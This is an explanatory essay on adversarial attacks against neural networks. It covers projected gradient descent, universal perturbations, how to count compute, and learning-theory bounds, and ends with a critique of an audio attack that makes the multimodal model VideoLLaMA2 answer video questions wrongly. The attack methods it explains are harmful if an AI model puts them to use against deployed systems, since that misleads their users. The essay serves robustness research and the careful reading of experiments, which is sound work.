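# Optimisation steps versus dataset size in adversarial attacks on neural networks

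## What an adversarial attack optimises and what it costs

An adversarial attack on a neural network searches for a small change to an input, called a perturbation, that makes the network fail. For example, an image classifier might name the wrong object, or a speech recogniser might transcribe the wrong words. Attackers use these searches to cause failures, and researchers use them to measure how easily a model fails. Both have limited computing time, which they can use to search for longer or over more examples. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of audio attacks on models that take in sound, video and text, reported that longer searches helped more than additional examples. Testing that claim requires specifying exactly what the search does and how much computation each part takes.

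### The search for one perturbation

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, classified a photograph of a panda as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern to the photograph, GoogLeNet classified it as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (figures from *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture). A person sees no difference between the two photographs. The pattern changed each number in the image by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale is the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

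Such a small change can matter because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average size $m$. If the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.007$ the sum grows by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply to them, so an attacker needs to find a direction instead of relying on random noise.

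The gradient supplies the direction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's fixed parameters and $\delta$ the perturbation. $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Most often it contains every $\delta$ whose entries are all at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, but some studies limit the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label runs a targeted attack, which minimises the loss for that label under the same bound.

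Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda's perturbation in a single step, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x + \delta^{t}, y))\big).$$

One update goes like this:

- The attacker adds the current perturbation $\delta^t$ to the input, runs the model forward and reads off the loss.
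- A backward computation gives the gradient: for each number in the input, how fast the loss would change if that number rose.
- The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves the perturbation by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction.
- The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ brings the result back inside the bound. For the largest-entry bound this just means clipping each entry to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.

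Take a pixel on the usual scale of 0 to 255, with $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$. If its current perturbation is +7 and the gradient is positive, the step gives +9 and the projection cuts it to +8. If the gradient is negative, the step gives +5 and the projection leaves it alone. (The word "descent" in the name is a little confusing, as the loss goes up. The method descends on the negative of the loss.)

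The first two operations, a forward and a backward pass for one input, make up one gradient evaluation. They account for nearly all of the computation, because taking the sign, adding and clipping take almost no computation compared with a pass through a large network.

The search may not find the worst perturbation inside the bound, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. Attackers therefore often repeat the search from several random starting points, and each repeat is called a restart. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, although they could not exclude a rare, much higher peak that gradient methods miss. So a failed attack shows only that this search, at this length, found no adversarial example. Projected gradient descent is still the usual choice, and *Adversarial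 Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) treats it as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

### One perturbation for many inputs

The per-input attacks described so far optimise a separate perturbation for each input. An attacker can instead optimise a single shared perturbation $\delta$, called a universal adversarial perturbation, that should work on whatever input it is added to. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is practical because the attacker computes $\delta$ once, in advance, and does almost no work during the attack. However, a shared perturbation generally needs to be larger. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) notes that earlier shared perturbations for ImageNet used a bound of 10 on the pixel scale, while per-input attacks often do considerable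 damage with a bound of 2.

To find a shared perturbation, the attacker collects $N$ training examples and maximises the average loss over them:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i).$$

Dataset size is the number of examples used to train the perturbation. The model's parameters stay frozen, and its own training data is not counted.

Computing the whole average would take $N$ gradient evaluations per step. Shafahi and colleagues avoided this by using the same method that trains the networks themselves. At each step they drew a small batch of $B$ examples, averaged the gradient over the batch, updated $\delta$ and projected it back inside the bound. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, recommend this method because a perturbation typically needs many examples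 to generalise to unseen data. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) calls it stochastic projected gradient descent. One run through all $N$ examples is a pass, which most papers call an epoch.

Because the usual loss has no upper limit, a perturbation could raise the average loss by making the model extremely wrong about one image without affecting the others. Shafahi and colleagues prevented this by capping each example's loss at a constant.

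The update rule also affects how far an attack lowers accuracy, separately from the amount of work. Shafahi and colleagues attacked an image classifier with 95.2% accuracy on clean test images, using 5,000 training examples in batches of 128. The shared perturbation reduced accuracy to 42.56% with plain gradient steps, and to between 13% and 14% with each of three other rules (momentum, the sign rule above, and Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry's step). Because a step count measures work rather than progress, comparing step counts means little unless the update rule stays the same.

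"More examples" can mean more training examples or more test inputs. More training examples give the optimiser a broader sample to fit and may produce a better shared perturbation. Test inputs are used to measure the attack's success, so adding more of them reduces sampling error but doesn't change the attack's strength. A per-input attack has no training examples in this sense, because it solves a separate optimisation problem for each test input and carries nothing over from one to the next. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, connect the two kinds of attack by shrinking the set of training examples. With one training example, a shared perturbation is a per-input perturbation for that example.

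### Access to the model and measures of success

Both searches need gradients. An attacker who can compute them through the target model has white-box access. One who cannot may run the search on a surrogate model they can inspect, then try the resulting input or perturbation on the target. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one the attacker optimised against. A transfer attack therefore needs the same resources as the search on the surrogate.

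One of the two main ways researchers report results is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. It depends on both the model and the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on perturbed images to make them more resistant. Their best network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour images, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% under transfer attacks. Because an attack can fail to find a perturbation that would fool the model, robust accuracy under any given attack is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the worst perturbation in the bound.

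The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attack works, and studies differ in what they count as working. Hussain and colleagues take only the inputs that the model answered correctly before the attack and report the fraction it gets wrong afterwards. Chaubey and colleagues define a "fooling rate" that counts every input whose predicted label changes, even if the original prediction was wrong. Park and colleagues count their targeted attacks as successful only when the model gives the input the attacker's chosen label.

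Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 clean test inputs, and an attack makes it wrong on 760 of those 950. The attack success rate on the first definition is 760/950, or 80%. If the attack also moves 30 of the other 50 inputs from one wrong label to another, the fooling rate is 790/1,000, or 79%, and robust accuracy is 190/1,000, or 19%. If the attacker had instead aimed for a particular label and produced it on 300 inputs, the targeted success rate would be 300/1,000, or 30%. Success rates can nearly match or differ by a factor of more than two depending on the definition, so rates from different studies can't be compared directly without checking which definition each used.

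### Counting gradient evaluations

For a shared perturbation, each step uses one batch, so

$$\text{gradient evaluations} = \text{steps} \times \text{batch size}.$$

For a given number of steps and batch size, the number of gradient evaluations does not depend on the number of training examples, $N$. $N$ only affects the number of passes over the data, which equals steps × batch size ÷ $N$. At batch size 1, 10 passes over 20,000 examples and 200 passes over 1,000 examples both take 200,000 steps and require 200,000 gradient evaluations.

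Extra training examples therefore require more data collection but no more compute, so a limited computing budget is no reason to prefer a small training set. A small set makes sense when the supply of data is limited. Collecting data may be trivial, for instance when an attacker can download a public image set, or it may be the main obstacle, as when the loss needs recordings with matching video, questions and correct answers.

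For per-input attacks the account is different:

$$\text{gradient evaluations} = \text{test inputs} \times \text{steps} \times \text{restarts}.$$

A test of 1,000 inputs with 20 steps and 10 restarts again takes up to 200,000 optimisation steps, though many implementations use fewer because they stop working on an input once they have broken it. When each input is attacked separately, every additional input adds compute, so an evaluator with a fixed budget has to trade off the number of inputs, steps and restarts. With a shared perturbation, each extra test input needs only a forward computation because the optimisation is already finished.

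Gradient evaluations are a better measure of an attack's compute than passes over the data, at least when comparing different methods. Shafahi and colleagues compared their attack with the original method for shared perturbations, which goes through the training images one at a time. For each image that does not yet fool the model, the original method solves a separate small problem to find the smallest extra change that would. Both methods made 10 passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet images. Against Inception V1, the original method took 9,856 seconds and theirs took 482. Against VGG16, the times were 6,076 and 953 seconds. By these timings, the two methods used very different amounts of compute, although Shafahi and colleagues describe the number of passes as a fixed computation budget.

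Gradient evaluations are also an imperfect unit, because one evaluation through a large audio-video model takes far more computation than one through a small image classifier. The count is therefore only comparable between attacks on the same model with inputs of similar length. Running time also depends on batch size. A graphics processor handles a batch in parallel, so 2,000 steps at batch size 100 will usually finish sooner than 200,000 steps at batch size 1, although both use 200,000 gradient evaluations. The two runs also search differently, because the first averages the gradient over 100 examples at each step, while the second takes many more steps with noisier gradients. The comparisons below keep batch size fixed.

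### Three fair comparisons

An experimenter can set steps against training examples in three ways that each answer a definite question. The table uses batch size 1.

| Comparison | Training examples | Steps | Passes | Gradient evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vary steps, $N$ fixed | 1,000 | 50,000 → 200,000 | 50 → 200 | 50,000 → 200,000 |
| Vary $N$, steps fixed | 1,000 → 20,000 | 200,000 | 200 → 10 | 200,000 |
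| Vary $N$, passes fixed | 1,000 → 20,000 | 10,000 → 200,000 | 10 | 10,000 → 200,000 |

Varying the number of steps with $N$ fixed measures how much a longer search improves the attack without more data. Of the three comparisons, only varying $N$ with steps fixed isolates the effect of data, since it measures how much a broader sample helps at the same compute.

Varying $N$ with passes fixed shows what an attacker gains by collecting more data and running the usual procedure on all of it. But it also changes the number of steps, which equals passes × $N$ ÷ batch size. At 10 passes, going from 1,000 to 20,000 examples multiplies the steps by 20. If the attack improves, the cause may be the broader sample, the longer search or both. The experiment can't separate these causes, though readers can easily take the result as evidence for the value of data.

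Real experiments often don't fit any single row of the table. When Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of training images, they used 100 passes for 500 images, 40 passes for 1,000 and for 2,000, and 10 passes for larger sets. That is 50,000, 40,000 and 80,000 gradient evaluations for the three smallest sets, so compute is roughly level across them. For the larger sets, compute grows in proportion to $N$, so its effect is confounded with that of the data.

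The least informative design changes the number of steps and the dataset size in opposite directions, comparing a long search on few examples with a short search on many. If the long search wins, the extra steps helped more than the extra data in that particular pairing, but the result does not show how much either contributed.

A stopping rule that counts passes over the data can also undo a careful design, because it allows more steps on a larger dataset. If an attack halts after 10 passes without improvement, then at batch size 1 it waits 10,000 steps with 1,000 examples and 200,000 steps with 20,000. A rule for shrinking the step size causes the same problem if it counts in passes. With a small $N$, the result also depends on which examples the attacker happened to draw, so a single run at each size is weak evidence. In a separate test of their loss cap, Shafahi and colleagues repeated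 each run on five random subsets of the training data, which would be sensible here too.

Let $A(T, N)$ be the attack success rate on fresh test inputs after $T$ steps on $N$ training examples, with the model, loss, size bound, batch size and update rule all fixed. The question is whether, from a given $T$ and $N$, doubling $T$ or doubling $N$ raises $A$ more. The answer could easily depend on the starting point. After only a few steps the perturbation has barely changed, so more examples can hardly help. With only one training example, further steps may just fit the perturbation more closely to that example. Doubling $T$ also doubles the compute, while doubling $N$ leaves it unchanged, so an attacker with plenty of data and little computing time might still do better to increase $N$ first, even where doubling $T$ would raise $A$ more.

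## What learning theory predicts about steps and examples

An attacker who optimises a shared perturbation on $N$ training examples wants it to work on other inputs too. Fitting a model to data poses the same problem, so learning theory, the mathematics of when a fit to a sample carries over to new cases, offers some tools.

### Optimisation error and estimation error

Let $J(\delta)$ be the average loss that a perturbation $\delta$ causes on fresh inputs, and $J_N(\delta)$ its average loss on the $N$ training examples. The attacker wants to maximise $J$ but can only compute $J_N$. Call the best perturbation for fresh inputs $\delta^*$, the best one for the training examples $\hat\delta_N$, and the one that the search has reached after $T$ steps $\delta_T$. All of them respect the size bound. The attack's shortfall is then

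$$J(\delta^*) - J(\delta_T) = \underbrace{J(\delta^*) - J(\hat\delta_N)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{J(\hat\delta_N) - J(\delta_T)}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

Estimation error comes from using a sample. More examples reduce it because $J_N$ moves closer to $J$, but more steps can't. Optimisation error comes from stopping the search before it has finished, and more steps reduce it.

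*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, introduced this split to analyse how models learn from data. It also includes an approximation error, which for an attack is the gap between what per-input attacks and the best shared perturbation can achieve under the same bound, and which doesn't depend on the number of steps or examples.

Let $\rho$ be the amount by which $\delta_T$ falls short of $\hat\delta_N$ on the training examples, and let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between $J$ and $J_N$ for any permitted perturbation. Switching from $J$ to $J_N$ and back adds at most $\Delta$ each way, so the total shortfall is at most $\rho + 2\Delta$. For the linear models that Bottou and Bousquet study, $\Delta$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$. On convex problems with a single bowl-shaped minimum, doubling the steps of stochastic gradient descent roughly halves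 $\rho$.

Suppose an attack followed those rates, with an optimisation error of 20 points of attack success rate and an estimation error of 4 points. Doubling the steps would gain 10 points, while doubling the examples would gain 1.2. After three doublings of the steps, the optimisation error would be down to 2.5 points, and doubling either the steps or the examples would gain about the same. After a fourth, doubling the examples would gain more. Reducing the larger error generally helps more, although the exact crossover depends on how fast each error falls.

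Bottou and Bousquet apply the same distinction to limits on data and computing time. When data is scarce and computing time is plentiful, the learner can make optimisation error negligible, but estimation error remains. When computing time is scarce, optimising roughly on more examples can work better than optimising precisely on fewer. If longer searches improved Hussain and colleagues' attack more than extra examples did, its optimisation error was most likely larger than its estimation error. A per-input attack has no training examples and therefore no estimation error, so only the search matters.

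At batch size 1, an attacker who goes through the examples in random order sees a new one at every step until the first pass ends. If the step sizes match, a run with 1,000 examples and a run with 20,000 are therefore statistically identical for the first 1,000 steps, and the extra examples can make a difference only after that. This prediction requires no assumptions about the model.

### Why the simplest guarantee fails

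How large is the estimation error likely to be? The simplest tool is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent samples. If a fixed perturbation succeeds on a share $p$ of all inputs and on a share $\hat p$ of $N$ randomly drawn ones, then

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| > t\big) \le 2e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with $N = 1{,}000$ gives $t = 0.043$, so the success rate measured on 1,000 inputs is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% confidence.

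But "fixed" means that the attacker chose the perturbation without looking at those inputs. That holds for test inputs and fails for training examples, because the search picks out whichever perturbation happens to do well on them. The usual repair is to demand that the estimate be accurate for every possible perturbation at once. Take a perturbation of 160,000 coordinates, which is ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second, and let each coordinate take 256 levels. There are $256^{160{,}000}$ such perturbations. Adding up the failure probabilities for all of them gives the requirement

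$$N \ge \frac{160{,}000 \ln 256 + \ln 40}{2t^2}.$$

A guarantee of plus or minus 10 points therefore requires about 44 million examples. With 1,000 examples, the guarantee is plus or minus 2,100 points, which is uninformative because the quantity can only range from 0 to 100. Even if each coordinate is restricted to two values, the largest permitted increase and the largest permitted decrease, the 10-point guarantee still requires 5.5 million examples.

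Actual perturbations generalise far better than this. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) introduced the method that goes through the training images one at a time. They used 10,000 images to compute perturbations for six ImageNet classifiers, with two kinds of size bound for each. In all twelve cases, the fooling rate on 50,000 unseen images was at most 2.4 percentage points below the rate on those 10,000 images, and in three cases it was higher.

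The counting argument is correct, but it allows for a network in which every perturbation behaves independently of every other, and no real network is like that. If a perturbation fitted to only a few examples works on many inputs, the reason must lie in the structure of the model, the data or the search.

### A guarantee that depends on the number of passes

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) bound the gap between training loss and test loss using the stability of the training method. They call a method $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any input by at most $\epsilon$, and they prove that the expected gap is then also at most $\epsilon$. This is because a stable method can't rely heavily on any one example, so it must treat the examples it has seen much like those it hasn't.

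For stochastic gradient descent at batch size 1, the argument follows two runs that share every random choice and differ in one of their $N$ examples:

- With probability $1 - 1/N$, a step draws an example that both runs have. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step size is small enough, the update can't push the two solutions further apart.
- With probability $1/N$, the step draws the example that differs. The solutions then move apart by at most $2\alpha_t L$, where $\alpha_t$ is the step size and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change.
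- Adding this up over $T$ steps gives an expected distance of at most $(2L/N)\sum_t \alpha_t$. The loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance.

So the guarantee is

$$\epsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

With a constant step size $\alpha$, this equals $2L^2\alpha T/N$, so the permitted gap grows in proportion to the number of passes, $T/N$. For the same number of steps, it is 20 times larger with 1,000 examples than with 20,000. Projecting back inside the size bound does not increase the permitted gap, because projection onto a convex set never moves two points further apart.

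A small gap isn't the same as a strong attack. A perturbation of zero has no gap and does nothing. Hardt and colleagues therefore combine the stability term, which grows with the number of steps, with the optimisation error, which falls. For the average of all the solutions visited, and with the best constant step size for the given $T$ and $N$, their result rearranges to

$$\text{expected shortfall} \le DL\sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \frac{2}{N}},$$

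where $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the best solution on the training examples. In this formula, doubling the steps helps more than doubling the examples only while $T < N/2$, which is less than half a pass. Going from one pass to infinitely many would cut the bound by just 18%. If an attack on a deep network keeps improving substantially over dozens of passes, it doesn't follow the convex picture, and its optimisation error must be falling much more slowly.

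There is good reason to expect such departures. The loss of a deep network is not convex in the perturbation, so two runs can drift apart even on steps where they draw the same example. Hardt and colleagues have a theorem for the non-convex case, but it requires the step size at step $t$ to be at most $c/t$ for some constant $c$, and attacks commonly use constant step sizes.

The theorem also covers plain gradient steps, whereas many attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry. When two runs have almost identical gradients, an entry near zero may still be positive in one and negative in the other, and the step then moves them apart by $2\alpha$ in that coordinate. Attacks also commonly use momentum. Hardt and colleagues left open whether stability holds with momentum. The title of *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) indicates that it does, but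 a result for momentum wouldn't automatically cover sign-based steps.

The constant $L$ is awkward too. It is large for any model that small perturbations can fool, and the bound grows with its square.

The bound is an upper limit on the average gap, so the gap can grow with the number of passes but doesn't have to. When Hardt and colleagues trained image and language networks on pairs of datasets that differed in one example, the distance between the resulting parameters grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where their theory allowed exponential growth. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap between training and test error. Those experiments fitted network parameters, so they are only indirect evidence about perturbations. The theorem is therefore best used to form hypotheses about how the number of passes affects attacks.

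### Shared directions in the decision boundary

The stability argument does not explain why a single perturbation would work on many inputs. One explanation involves the decision boundary, the surface in input space where two labels score equally. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label points toward the nearest part of this surface. If these smallest perturbations pointed in unrelated directions for different images, a shared perturbation would do little better than random noise.

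Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label for each of many images, then looked for a small set of directions that would account for most of these perturbations. For CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, a random combination of the 100 leading directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of a separate set of images. Random noise of the same Euclidean length fooled it on 10%, and their optimised perturbation on 85%.

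In a similar test in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), random combinations of only 5 leading directions fooled 36% of images from a separate split. The figure was 1.7% in another case, where the per-image perturbations were less concentrated in a few directions. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) exploits the same kind of regularity inside the network. It computes the input directions that most change the network's intermediate features, and gets relatively good shared perturbations from relatively few images.

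Shared directions greatly reduce the number of perturbations that matter. If the attacker could combine only 100 directions, fixed in advance from other data, at 256 levels each, the counting argument above would require about 28,000 examples instead of 44 million. With 1,000 examples the guarantee would still be weak, at 53 points, so the number of directions explains a lot of the discrepancy but not all of it.

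*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), a second paper from the same group, proves theorems about this geometry. The first assumes that the boundary is flat near each image and that the shortest routes to it, scaled to length 1, lie almost within $m$ dimensions. Under these assumptions, there is a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt{m}$ that changes most labels when the attacker either adds or subtracts it. Random noise needs a length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. However, $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes for deep networks, and the resulting bound is too loose to explain how small real shared perturbations are.

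Their second model allows a curved boundary. If the boundary bends around the images along the same $m$ directions, with curvature at least $\kappa$, then a random perturbation from those directions changes most labels at a length of about $1/(\kappa\sqrt{m}) + 1/\sqrt{\kappa}$, which shrinks as $\kappa$ grows.

To test this, they measured the curvature near 100 training images from CIFAR10 for LeNet, a small classifier, and drew random perturbations from the most curved directions. These fooled the classifier on nearly 85% of unseen images and were a fifth as long as random noise would need to be. Their earlier method reached a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 images. I find this the most informative result for comparing steps and data, because it shows that the number of examples an attack needs depends on what it extracts from each one. The curvature method needs fewer images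 but more computation for each, since curvature takes more work to compute than a gradient.

The evidence is narrow. The 85% figure comes from one small network on small images, and for larger ImageNet networks the paper mostly shows cross-sections of the boundary. The theorems prove only that good shared perturbations exist, and don't give the number of steps a gradient search needs to find one.

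### Perturbations as dominant features

Another explanation is based on what the network detects. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues fed a classifier an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, then compared the logits, which are the class scores before they are converted to probabilities. For a targeted shared perturbation, the logits of the sum correlated strongly with those of the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those of the image. For per-input perturbations, the reverse was true. They concluded that a shared perturbation carries features of its own and that the images act as background noise.

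If that's right, the choice of training images should hardly matter. They tested this by computing targeted perturbations from three other photograph collections instead of ImageNet, with 1,000 steps at batch size 32. Against the classifier VGG16, perturbations computed from ImageNet had a targeted success rate of 75.0%, and those from the substitutes had rates of 75.1%, 74.7% and 73.4%. Across five networks, the largest drop in success rate was 7 points, for photographs of places on VGG19. These figures are averages over eight target classes, and success rates often varied more between classes than between datasets.

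This suggests that each training image contributes a gradient made of a common signal and its own noise, and that a moderate number of images is enough to average out the noise. The optimiser then needs steps to build up the feature. If so, estimation error would shrink quickly as images are added, and optimisation error would often be the bottleneck. But Zhang and colleagues varied the source of the images, not their number, so they didn't test this directly. The explanation also has clear limits, because white images and Gaussian noise worked worse than photographs, so arbitrary noise can't fully replace training images, and the perturbation was less dominant in untargeted attacks.

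Park and colleagues varied the number of images, $N$, used to make each targeted perturbation. They added the perturbations to images and relabelled each image with its perturbation's target. Then they trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary ones. Since only the perturbations carried information about the labels, the classifier's accuracy measures how much of their signal is useful for real classification. Accuracy was 74.5% at $N = 1$, 57.4% at $N = 8$, 21.8% at $N = 32$ and 19.1% at $N = 256$. So optimising over many images produces a different kind of pattern, and most of the change happens by $N = 32$. The experiment didn't measure attack success, so it doesn't show how many examples a strong attack needs.

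### How many inputs one perturbation can control

Both explanations assume that a successful perturbation exploits something common to many inputs. It might also succeed on its training examples by exploiting each one separately. *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) measures how many images one perturbation can fit this way. Fort assigned each image a random target class out of 1,000 and optimised a single perturbation to send every image to its own target. After 200 steps against ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, the perturbation succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160.

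No rule connects an image to a randomly chosen target, so there is nothing to generalise. The perturbation had in effect memorised 160 arbitrary targets, or about 1,600 bits.

Fort explains this with a rough model. Suppose $M$ regions surround each image, each with a confident class, and the regions around different images are unrelated. A random perturbation hits all $n$ targets among $C$ classes with probability $(1/C)^n$, so a solution should exist as long as $M(1/C)^n \ge 1$. That gives

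$$n_{\max} \approx \frac{\log M}{\log C}.$$

Controlling 100 images with 1,000 classes thus implies around $10^{300}$ regions near each image.

Perfect success on a hundred or so training examples may be no evidence that an attack will work on fresh inputs. With many thousands of examples, memorising each one is less plausible, so high training success is better evidence of a shared pattern. The figure of 160 isn't a general threshold, however. The perturbations were larger than the common limit of 8 on the pixel scale, and lower-resolution images allowed fewer simultaneous attacks. An untargeted attack also needs only some wrong class, rather than one particular class in a thousand, so a perturbation could probably memorise more examples that way. In larger batches the optimiser likely concentrated on the easier images, which makes the maximum hard to define.

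### Predictions for experiments

The theory gives no numbers for a real attack, but it makes testable predictions. With $N$ fixed, the success rate on test inputs should rise with the number of steps and then level off, because more steps reduce only optimisation error. Success on the training examples may keep rising after that. The test curve should level off at a higher success rate for larger $N$, with smaller gains once there are enough examples to identify the shared directions or features. Curves for different $N$ should coincide at first and separate only after the first pass through the smallest set.

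An experimenter can tell which error is holding an attack back by measuring success on the training examples as well. If it is low on both training examples and test inputs, and more steps raise both, the search was too short. If it is high on the training examples and much lower on test inputs, the attacker needs more examples. (Low success that more steps don't improve could mean a poor update rule, or simply a size bound too tight for any shared perturbation.)

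Many passes over few examples should eventually cause overfitting. Test success would then peak and decline while training success continued to climb, and the decline should come after fewer steps when $N$ is smaller. This prediction is the least certain, because the size bound and a cap on each example's loss both limit how closely the optimiser can fit individual examples. If the examples share strong directions, the decline might also be too slow to appear in a run of practical length.

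## The audio attack experiment that varied both

Hussain and colleagues varied both the number of steps and the number of training examples, so their results can test these predictions. They attacked models that answer questions about a video using its images and sound. The attacker controls only the sound, and any wrong answer counts as a success.

### How the attack works

The main target was VideoLLaMA2, which feeds the outputs of an image encoder and a separate audio encoder into a language model. The videos and questions came from AVQA, a collection of about 57,000 clips of everyday scenes with multiple-choice questions. With the original audio, VideoLLaMA2 answered 95.6% of the test questions correctly.

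The attacker optimises one shared perturbation, a ten-second sound made of 160,000 samples. If a clip is longer, the sound repeats from the beginning. The search minimises the log-probability of the correct answer,

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \sum_{j} \log p_\theta(a_j \mid a_{<j},\, x + \delta,\, v,\, q),$$

where $x$ is the audio, $v$ the video, $q$ the question, and $a_j$ the $j$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct answer.

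Each step uses one audio clip. The attacker adds the perturbation to the audio and divides the sum by its peak to keep it in the valid range from −1 to 1. The Adam optimiser then updates the perturbation with a learning rate of 0.0001, and the attacker clips it to the size bound. The search normally starts from a recording of ringing bells, which gave more natural-sounding perturbations than random noise. At the end, the attacker keeps the perturbation from the pass with the lowest average training loss.

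### The nine runs

In an appendix to the January 2026 version, Hussain and colleagues list nine combinations of examples and steps. The last column below shows steps divided by examples, which is the number of passes at batch size 1. That column is not in their paper.

| Training examples | Steps | Attack success rate | Passes (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 1.93% | 10 |
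| 20,000 | 400,000 | 73.64% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 2.16% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 78.82% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 93.15% | 50 |
| 2,000 | 300,000 | 10.27% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 121,000 | 36.76% | 121 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 64.07% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 372,000 | 87.00% | 372 |

A success rate of about 2% means the attack failed. Elsewhere in the paper, five perturbations optimised for a different model or a different dataset scored between 1.80% and 2.30% on VideoLLaMA2 and AVQA. The two runs at about 2% did no better than these, even though one of them had taken 200,000 steps.

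The main AVQA results use 2,000 test inputs, of which the model gets about 1,900 right without an attack. If the nine runs used the same test, the 95% margin of error on each success rate is about 2 percentage points or less. The large differences between these nine perturbations are therefore not due to sampling error, but their cause is still unknown.

### Comparisons that hold one quantity fixed

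With the number of training examples fixed, more steps raised the success rate every time. Doubling the steps raised it from 1.93% to 73.64% with 20,000 examples, and from 2.16% to 78.82% with 10,000. Increasing the steps further, from 200,000 to 500,000, added another 14 percentage points with 10,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, the success rate was still rising after 372 passes through the data, so there was no sign of overfitting from repeated passes even with the smallest set.

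With the number of steps fixed at 200,000, success was 64.07% with 1,000 examples, 78.82% with 10,000 and 1.93% with 20,000. The gain of 15 points from 1,000 to 10,000 examples is consistent with theory, because a broader sample reduces estimation error. Theory doesn't explain the loss of 77 points from 10,000 to 20,000. At batch size 1, those two runs differ only in how often each clip is used, which is 20 times with 10,000 examples and 10 times with 20,000. The success of a shared perturbation shouldn't depend so heavily on repeating clips instead of using new ones.

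Doubling the examples from 10,000 to 20,000, and so doubling the steps, lowered the success rate from 2.16% to 1.93% at 10 passes and from 78.82% to 73.64% at 20 passes. If the total number of steps determined success, the runs with 20,000 examples should have done much better. In these four runs, success instead rose with the number of passes. But the number of passes doesn't explain the results for smaller sets, since 1,000 examples needed 200 passes to reach 64% while 10,000 examples reached 79% in 20.

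Across all nine runs, the number of steps still predicts success better than the number of examples. The rank correlation with success, which would be 1 if a higher number always meant more success, is 0.68 for steps and −0.20 for examples. This is the best support in the data for the general claim, though the runs are unevenly spaced.

Hussain and colleagues illustrate the claim with a different comparison, 87.00% for 1,000 examples and 372,000 steps against 1.93% for 20,000 examples and 200,000 steps. Both quantities change at once, and the other rows show how little the 85-point difference reveals about either one:

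- Starting from the weak run, cutting the examples to 1,000 at 200,000 steps gains 62 points. Extending the search to 372,000 steps then gains 23.
- Extending the search to 400,000 steps first, with 20,000 examples, gains 72 points. Cutting the examples to 1,000 then gains 13, with slightly fewer steps.

Steps account for about a quarter of the difference by one route and more than four fifths by the other. On both routes, more data made the attack worse, which is a stronger and stranger result than data helping less than steps. The researchers also write that configurations with "only a few thousand training samples" exceeded 80% after long optimisation, but the only run of that size used 2,000 examples and reached 10.27%.

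### Other explanations for the pattern

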